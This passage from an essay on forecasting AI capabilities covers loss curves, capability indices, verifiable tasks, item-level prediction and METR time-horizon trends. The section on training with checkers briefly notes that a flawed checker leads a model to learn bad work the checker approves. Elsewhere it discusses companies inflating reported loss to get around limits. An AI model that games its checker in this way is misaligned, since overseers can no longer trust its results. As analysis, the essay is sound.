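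Another possibility is that recent models have trained on more code. Their loss on code would then have improved faster than their loss on other text, and the bend would exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that their losses on the three were strongly correlated. This is only mild evidence against the objection, because OpenAI's models could still behave differently.

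Anthropic's losses are a better check because they come from another company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki by publishing them on December 4. 机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, but its figures suggest a smaller change than OpenAI's:

| Anthropic models | Change in loss | Average fall per year |
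|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to the best internal model (April to November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Loss fell about 2.4 times as fast in 2026 as in the earlier period. That figure is probably too high, because the early period doesn't include internal models that were ahead of the released ones. Anthropic's data therefore support some acceleration, but much less than a sevenfold one.

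More computing power is unlikely to explain most of OpenAI's recent progress. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its loss was 0.876, only about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. At that rate, reducing the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 would take more than a thousand times as much compute, in less than two years. Better data and methods must have contributed much of the improvement. Kaplan says the same about Anthropic, where most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training.

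This makes the new rate harder to extrapolate. A company can decide years ahead how many chips to buy, but discoveries might stop next year or, as Pachocki thinks possible, arrive in much greater numbers as soon as 2027. OpenAI's loss is probably falling faster than before, and the new rate is a reasonable basis for a forecast of a few months. Extending it for several years would be rash, because the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and no model can predict all text perfectly.

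### The same loss with very different abilities

A forecaster who could predict loss perfectly would still be unsure what the resulting systems could do. Kaplan shows this by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
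| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's index, although someone judging by loss alone would have expected the two to be about equally capable. By Epoch's rough conversion, 18 points corresponds to a time horizon about twelve times as long. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below both o1 and o3.

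The difference comes mostly from post-training, which this loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect, since all three had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

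*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If a company announces a base model with a very low loss, a forecaster can reasonably expect that, after further training, it will be at least as useful as earlier models with a similar loss. But a high loss is only weak evidence that a system will lack capabilities. Someone who followed only OpenAI's losses from 2023 to 2025 would have seen almost no progress during the years in which reasoning models appeared.

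Ranking by loss can also give the wrong order among the newest models. An internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, from September, had a higher loss, 0.243, but also a higher score, 177.4. The scores differ by only 1.6 points, so this is a much weaker example than GPT-4.5 and o3.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Ivanov measured the loss of each base model in a way that doesn't depend on its tokenizer, then fitted

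index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date.

The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain in score when base-model loss stays the same. It was 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have happened with no improvement in loss.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, which suggests forecasters should use loss and release date together. But this figure comes from the same models Ivanov used to estimate the formula, and predicting new models would be a harder test. The yearly gain at a fixed loss also isn't constant. OpenAI's models gained 18 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, because the company had just begun large-scale reinforcement learning. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the best closed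 models.

OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast in 2026, but its capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much. Its score on Epoch's index rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra the following September, or about 21 points a year. That is one and a half times Epoch's average of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the index comparable to the one in loss. This suggests that loss does not determine ability. A forecast that multiplied expected capability growth by seven to match the change in loss would have been far too high.

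### Why loss doesn't show which abilities will appear

Loss is an average over all tokens, and common tokens dominate it, so a model can improve greatly at something rare without changing the average much. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in a piece of reasoning, and the model's probability for the right step rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token drops by 4.5, but the average drops by only 0.0045, which is equivalent to about eleven days of progress at OpenAI's new rate.

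A lower loss can even go with a worse test score. On a multiple-choice question, the model has to give the right answer a higher probability than each of the wrong ones:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 10% | 35% |
| Loss on the right answer | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

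A newer model can give the right answer a higher probability than an older model did and still get the question wrong if it gives another option an even higher one. Loss doesn't measure how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Such cases partly cancel out over many questions, but they make individual test scores much harder to predict than loss.

Researchers often forecast test scores by first predicting loss from the size of the model and the amount of training, then predicting the score from the loss. Errors in the first step carry over into the second. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, a curve that went directly from the training details to the score extrapolated better than the two-step method. This is encouraging for forecasting scores on known tests, although the largest of those models was far smaller than today's best. A direct curve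 also can't predict the score on a test that doesn't exist yet.

Loss is a better guide when developers train all the models the same way. In one family of models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, models of different sizes that had reached the same loss were improving on much the same tokens. A company comparing its own base models can therefore rely on loss more than an outsider comparing models with different data and training methods. KIberblick also cites a January preprint from Google DeepMind which found that the model with the lower perplexity isn't necessarily the better one.

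Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for decades, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. This is a serious objection to using Pachocki's list for forecasting, because the list has only four entries and matches losses with abilities that people had already seen. Someone could easily draw up a similar list with release dates or chip counts in place of losses. A convincing test would be to publish a specific prediction before anyone trains the model, such as which kinds of research problem a model with a loss of 0.70 will solve after a stated amount of post-training.

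Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. Equal drops in loss may represent very different amounts of progress, which adds to Lewis's objection that better predictions don't make a model proportionally more useful. Pachocki acknowledges this and notes that small improvements close to the floor could correspond to large jumps.

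### Comparing companies, and the risk of gaming

Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. These losses can't be compared directly because the companies use different data and different units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two loss curves. The unit alone can make a large difference. A loss of 0.76 per token is 0.19 per character if the average token has four characters, or 0.25 if it has three.

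A fair comparison would need the same text for every model, loss measured per character or byte, and confidence that none of the models had trained on the text. Ivanov could do this for open-weight models by downloading them and testing them on text written after their training data ended. Outsiders can't do the same for closed models unless the companies give them access to the base models. It is therefore almost impossible at present to settle a forecast that one company's loss will fall below another's, but a forecast about a single company's losses can be settled if that company keeps publishing them.

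Developers could also change their models' losses on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable it was. A subtler change could also mislead a forecaster. If a model gave one in every hundred correct tokens a probability of one in a million, its loss would rise by about 0.13, enough to cancel ten months of progress at OpenAI's new rate.

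Kaplan lists more realistic ways to raise pretraining loss, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training) declines toward the end of pretraining, or adding other training goals. A company might do this without making its finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company loses almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company has to weaken its product or misreport the result.

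The loss figures published so far are less suspect, because most of the models predate any proposal to limit loss. If limits take effect, companies will have a reason to report higher losses and to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning. The relationship between loss and capability in older models could then become a poor guide to new ones. Forecasters who rely on it should check regularly whether new models still score about as expected for their reported loss.

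## Predicting which tasks a system will succeed at

Loss and capability indices describe a model's overall strength, but they don't show whether it will succeed at a particular task. How hard people find the task is an unreliable guide, as GPT-4's mistakes on easy questions showed. Forecasters can instead consider the text the model was trained on, the kinds of success its developers could reward, and what the task requires.

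### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Language models are first trained to predict text, most of it from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training should still affect how models perform on other tasks. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text. They expected this even for tasks that can be solved by following a rule, where likelihood should make no difference.

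A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. Given a sentence shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The 13-place shift is over 100 times as common on the internet as the 12-place shift.

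McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What differed | Accuracy, likely or common version | Accuracy, unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The right answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The right answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
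| Encode a sentence with a 13-place shift | The input | 21% | 11% |

A simple formula, Bayes' rule, shows how this can happen. The odds that a model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one are roughly

(how much better the right answer fits the cipher) × (how common the right answer is as text, relative to the wrong one).

Suppose the right sentence fits 20 times as well as the wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common. The odds of the right sentence are then 20 to 100, or 1 to 5, so the model will usually write the wrong one. If the model got better at decoding and the right sentence fit 2,000 times as well, the odds would be 20 to 1 in its favor. The effect of how common an answer is should therefore shrink as models get better at a task, though it may not disappear.

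Reasoning models seem to follow this pattern. In a 2024 follow-up, the same five researchers tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on likely text than on unlikely text, and it needed less written reasoning for likely text.

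Current models are far stronger than o1, and many can run programs. A few lines of code decode every shift equally well, so a system that writes such code avoids most of the problem. A forecaster can check whether the effect remains in a newer system by testing it on matched pairs, such as 100 ordinary sentences and 100 scrambled ones in the same cipher.

Likelihood is also only one of several influences on performance. In the word puzzles described earlier, models repeatedly missed "data", a common word. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which they expected errors, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than those in most everyday work. They also left the effects of later training for future research.

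### What developers can reward

Later training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It therefore works best on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and reliably.

Suppose a model succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts. Then 10,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. A program that takes one second per check can find them in under three hours, while an expert who takes half an hour per check would need 5,000 hours. Mistakes in checking can be as harmful as delay. If the checker wrongly approves 1% of the failures, it will reward about 100 bad results along with the ten good ones, and the model will mostly learn to produce bad work that the checker approves. If the model never succeeds, it has no successes to learn from, however accurate the checker is.

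Systems should improve sooner at tasks whose results can be checked, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and can make many attempts quickly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Folding laundry meets them less well because each attempt with a real robot takes time and can't be sped up thousands of times, although a camera can easily check the result.

METR's November 2026 update is a useful test of this prediction because Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

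The results fit the prediction about where models are weak, but they also suggest that models are improving there. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need for its own research. The update also includes few judgment tasks, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out, so forecasters have very little data to fit a trend to. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

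Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI improving slowly at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. If the lag stayed at two years, AI would be as good at hard-to-check work around the end of 2028 as it is at coding now.

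One of Todd's examples is LMCA, a test built from more than a thousand arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI safety. METR (2026) used it in September to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. The philosophical task in the November update is probably the same test or a similar one.

The Remote Labor Index also supports Todd's view, because the best score has risen very fast even though people judge the results. But a freelance client supplies a detailed brief, which makes the work easier to judge than a research idea whose value may take years to emerge.

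*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's research ideas in political science with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This roughly fits the feedback argument, because methodologists largely agree on what makes a design weak, while the worth of a question is much more disputed. Because the comparison used only one scholar's work, the result may partly reflect that scholar's strengths.

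*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Developers can measure whether such code is fast and gives the right output, so a forecast of high success wherever checking is easy would have been wrong here. The failures don't contradict the claim about speed of improvement, since figures from one date can't show a trend.

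Evidence about judgment is scarce partly because of how researchers test AI. Naam notes that evaluators favor tasks machines can mark, which leaves the messier parts of real work out of most benchmarks. A forecaster can therefore have good data on the tasks that are easy to train and almost none on the others. For now, verifiability is a good reason to expect quick improvement from a model that already succeeds sometimes, though it is rather weak evidence of a high success rate today.

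### Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities

An average score doesn't help much in predicting whether a system will succeed at an individual task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult American math exam for high-school students. Someone who knew only that figure would have to give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict success on each item separately. Their method has four steps:

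1. Rate every item on 18 demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the item has appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests, and volume, or how much work it involves.
2. Run a model on a collection of rated items. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.
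3. For each demand, select the items on which no other demand is rated higher, and plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities together form its profile.
4. Train a small statistical program on the model's successes and failures, so that it can predict the chance of success on a new item from the item's ratings. This program also uses a nineteenth number, the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

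In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating the puzzle's demands at about 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model that is weak at arithmetic can still answer correctly, but one whose ability to understand other minds is only 2 will probably fail. The ratings therefore also help explain why the model is expected to fail.

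The choice of test items affects a model's profile much less than its average score. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Copying the hardest items 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their predictions by AUROC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of each question.

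| Items to predict | Demand ratings, average of 15 models | Trained language model, average of 15 models | Demand ratings, GPT-4o only | Demand ratings, o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The ratings do clearly better than the trained language model on new benchmarks, the case most like a real forecast, but the two do about equally well on familiar tasks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

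But accuracy fell most for reasoning models. The method scored 0.71 for o1, meaning it put 29% of the pairs in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 got 84% of the collection right. Today's models would probably get even more of it right, so until someone adds harder items, a forecaster should expect accuracy closer to 0.71 than to 0.84 on unfamiliar work.

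The method also describes only models that already exist. Forecasting what next year's model can do requires estimating its profile first. The 15 models provide some guidance. Larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models were better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, though this last result rests on only about 300 items. A small new reasoning model would therefore probably gain in those abilities but still lack knowledge.

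### How far the scales depend on people

Zhou and colleagues took the list of abilities largely from psychology, with additions from research on animals and AI, and wanted people to be able to understand every scale. Five people rated a sample of items and agreed on a consensus, and GPT-4o then rated the whole collection. Its ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o understand the levels similarly, but it can't show that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

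Two of the scales still refer to people directly. Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to complete the task. The everyday knowledge scale covers what most people in a society learn from daily life.

The scales rest on human concepts and judgment, but hardly at all on how well any group of people performs, and none of them uses human test scores. A model's measured ability in logical reasoning would stay the same if everyone became better at logic or if a company released a stronger model. Values on a capability index, by contrast, can shift when a new model is released, because researchers fit all the models together.

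Researchers can reduce the dependence further. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to pick smaller sets of test items and lists 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success almost as well as the full set.

### A library's new shelf codes

Suppose a library wants AI to assign new shelf codes to 5,000 books. Each code consists of the second and fourth letters of the author's surname, a subject number from the library's own list, and the year of publication written backward. If bridges are subject 318, a 1987 book about bridges by Morrison becomes OR-318-7891. The job has two parts, and the ratings in this table are invented.

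| | Forming the code | Choosing the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Is the right answer likely text? | No, the code appears nowhere else | Yes, subjects have ordinary names |
| Can developers or users check it cheaply? | Yes, with a short program | Only by asking a librarian, and librarians may disagree |
| Highest demands | Atypicality 5, logical reasoning 1 | Knowledge of social sciences 3, identifying relevant information 3 |
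| Forecast | Unreliable if the model writes each code itself, nearly perfect if it writes a program to do so | Usually right, with errors on books that fit several subjects |

A forecaster who looked only at the low rating for logical reasoning would have expected no trouble with the codes. But the correct answer is an unlikely one, which is a warning sign because a model may produce a more familiar kind of shelf mark instead. The library can use the check to reject every wrongly formed code with almost no effort, but it has no similar check for wrong subjects.

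*On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on AI's uneven abilities, treats a job as a series of steps and multiplies their success rates to decide how to divide the work between a person and an AI system. Suppose the system forms 99% of codes correctly and chooses the right subject for 80% of books, while a librarian manages 95% and 97%. The system alone would get about 79% of the records right, and the librarian alone about 92%. If the librarian chooses the subjects and the system forms the codes, about 96% will be right. Dividing the work this way requires comparing the system with the librarian, though forecasting the system's own success rates didn't.

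The library should still try the system on a random sample of books before relying on these predictions. If it chose the right subject for 160 of 200 books, its true success rate would probably be between about 74% and 86%. The three questions can't give such a precise figure, so they are more useful for deciding what to test, or when the system doesn't exist yet.

### What the human brain can still tell a forecaster

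All three methods start from existing models. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks this is a mistake for forecasts more than a few years ahead. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks that it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the resources that a human brain needs.

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers could do only what programmers could specify, but systems that learned from examples soon disproved this. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of important AI capabilities that didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Extending the trends for the abilities in that table would have missed most of what AI became known for.

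Erdil's argument is that the brain proves certain resources are sufficient for any mental task that people can do:

- It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- By the age of 30, about a billion seconds, it has used around 10²⁴ operations for learning.
- It learns from the experience of a single lifetime.
- Its learning method takes up much less than 100 megabytes, a limit that Erdil derives from the size of the genome, and evolution found it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

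AI developers already have the first two and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase in the total computing spent on the search for such a method is equally likely to produce it. Developers had spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by 2025, which leaves 15 to 19 tenfold increases before the total reaches 10⁴⁵. If they manage three by 2030, their chance of finding the method by then is 16–20%. Erdil lowers this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

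The 10% depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal chances, for which there is no direct evidence. It's also a forecast of human-level AI, so it can't help the library. Erdil's idea about the order of tasks is more relevant, because he expects AI to reach human performance first where it has more data than people do and where the brain's methods are least efficient. Evolution had far longer to refine seeing and moving than scientific reasoning, so science should be easier to automate than its difficulty for people suggests. Erdil published this in March 2025, and the later successes in mathematics and slow progress of household robots fit it well.

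*On Jaggedness* raises a good objection to predicting that AI will struggle with the skills evolution rewarded in humans. AI has matched or passed people at recognizing faces, producing language and understanding what others think, which evolution presumably rewarded. Scientific reasoning may have been useful to our ancestors too. The essay also imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries but lose to the best human at selling business software.

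Erdil could reply that the enormous amounts of data available for faces and language outweighed the brain's better methods. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a forecaster can explain an early success by the data and a late one by evolution. The theory is useful for forecasting only if someone estimates both factors before the result is known.

Knowing whether people can do a task with modest resources, and whether plenty of training data exists for it, is most useful when every current model scores close to zero. A model's profile can show that it will fail such a task today, but there is no trend to extend, and predicting that scores would stay at zero would have been a very poor forecast for ARC-AGI-3. If both conditions hold, a forecaster has some reason to give a sudden improvement more weight than current scores suggest, but not to predict when it will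 happen.

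## Turning a measurement into a dated forecast and scoring it

Knowing which tasks suit today's systems doesn't tell a forecaster when later systems will master the others. For a date, the forecaster needs a yardstick with a trend and has to decide how far to trust it. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the criterion, including who measures the result and on which day it counts.
2. Choose two yardsticks that can disagree.
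3. Fit a trend to past results.
4. Test whether the slope of the trend has changed.
5. Allow for changes in the test and in the inference budget.
6. Widen the interval to cover errors that the trend line leaves out.
7. State probabilities.
8. Record them, with the date and the reasons.
9. Score them when the date arrives.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good example to work through, because Cotra published the numbers and explained in March why they already looked too low.

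### The forecast of 24 hours

As of January 14, the best model METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Cotra reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress might have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below around 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above around 40.

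The arithmetic behind such a forecast is

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months).

Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026. Starting from five hours, the answer depends enormously on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 18 hours |
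| 4.3 months (131 days) | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 3.0 | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months (109 days) | Time Horizon 1.0, models since 2024 | 3.6 | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 4.4 | 109 hours |

METR published the three shorter doubling times on January 29, two weeks after Cotra's forecast, although the measurements behind the 109-day figure were already public. Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours is almost exactly what a 131-day doubling time would give. Two of the four doubling times would have given well over 40 hours.

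### A criterion that outlives the test

The forecast's median was above the 16 hours that METR's suite could reliably measure, and its 80th percentile was longer than any task in the suite. No choice of doubling time could fix this problem. Cotra noticed it in March and doubted that METR could build enough new tasks of a similar kind to keep up through the end of the year.

Such a forecast needs a fallback. It could say that the figure from METR's next suite will count, and that the forecast is void if METR publishes no figure by March 31, 2027. The extra three months matter because METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and publication can come much later. A model released on December 20 would probably have no figure by December 31. METR also corrects its figures, as it did in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its calculations, so the result can depend on the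 day the figure is read, as it can with Epoch's index.

The second measure should use different tasks, and preferably come from a different organization that grades differently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, compared METR's trend with Epoch's capability index and found that progress on both had roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. This agreement is useful support, but programs grade most of the tests behind both measures, so the same weakness in automated grading could distort both.

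Human judgments of a model's work are more likely to disagree with its index score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. A forecaster should give this trial more weight than the index in predicting when AI will do research-office work, but can mostly ignore it in predicting the index itself.

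### Fitting the line on the right scale

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a straight line fits them only after taking logarithms. Test scores need a similar transformation, and skipping it can produce very large errors. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A straight line through the percentages would reach 12% two years later. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise at a constant rate instead, as in the formula for Epoch's index, the score would reach 42%.

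Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits making this mistake. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

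### One slope or two

In January, the measurements since 2024 and the bend in Epoch's index were reasonably good but not conclusive evidence that time horizons had begun to double faster. But forecasters had recently expected a similar speedup and been disappointed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2.3 hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, somewhat faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days.

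After METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that, after OpenAI's o3, the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope but the 50% horizon hadn't, even though the two had previously moved together. One explanation, which some METR staff shared, was that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

A forecaster can test for a bend in the trend by fitting one line and then two to the older data, and checking which predicts the latest results better. With only a handful of top models a year, the test will often be inconclusive, and the forecaster then has to give each slope a weight. Weighting the 3.6-month doubling time at about 23% and the seven-month one at 77% gives Cotra's median of 24 hours, if the weights apply to the number of doublings. Equal weights would have given 33 hours.

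Todd's forecasts from 2025 were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were also too low. *METR Time Horizons* instead expected forecasts to be too high, because growth would slow during 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast rate to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which they probably couldn't keep up for much more than another year. The argument was sensible and may still prove right about 2027.

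### When the test changes

A model's measured time horizon can change without any change in the model. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences may be due to chance in individual runs, though o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. At a seven-month doubling time, o3's drop equals about two months of progress.

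A larger inference budget can also lengthen a model's time horizon. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. A forecast should therefore either state a limit or use METR's usual one.

New tasks are a bigger problem because they can change the slope. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compares seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its suite, and fits

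log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon).

If the new version made every horizon 20% longer, *b* would be 1 and the doubling time wouldn't change. Costa finds a *b* of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90. METR's doubling times from the new version are 131 and 89 days, so *b* accounts for most of the difference between the two trends.

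It also changes what a threshold means. On the old version, going from Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings. On the new one, the same improvement would be about 2.8 doublings, from 320 minutes to about 37 hours. Using the ends of Costa's interval instead of 1.206 gives a range of 27 to 50 hours. The conversion also extends the relationship far beyond the seven systems, none of which had a horizon much above five hours. Even so, a forecast of "24 hours" is incomplete unless it specifies the version of the test.

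Costa also compares MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For six systems that took both, the slope relating their scores is 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentage points. The tests therefore seem to differ by a simple shift in log-odds but not in percentage points, and we can't tell from the data which scale is right. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both. Testers who replace a benchmark should therefore run far more old models on the new one than they usually do.

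### How wide the interval should be

A confidence interval around a trend line usually covers only the scatter of the points. Cotra's question had at least three larger sources of error, which a forecaster can roughly add up in doublings. This calculation is illustrative and made with hindsight.

- The starting point was uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite ran from 1.8 to 21.1 hours, which is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings.
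- The two candidate slopes led to results 1.75 doublings apart. If there was an 80% chance that the truth lay between them, the standard deviation is about 0.7.
- The test might change. An invented allowance of a factor of 1.5 in either direction adds about 0.6.

The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is √(0.9² + 0.7² + 0.6²), or about 1.3 doublings. With a median of 33 hours, this puts the 20th percentile at about 16 hours and the 80th at about 70. Cotra's interval of 15 to 40 hours is about two-thirds as wide on a logarithmic scale.

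This still omits the uncertainty in human working times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. Errors can also be correlated. If noise made Claude Opus 4.5 look better than it was, it also made the recent slope look steeper, so a forecaster who extends that slope from Opus 4.5's measured time horizon counts the same error twice.

### What METR found in November

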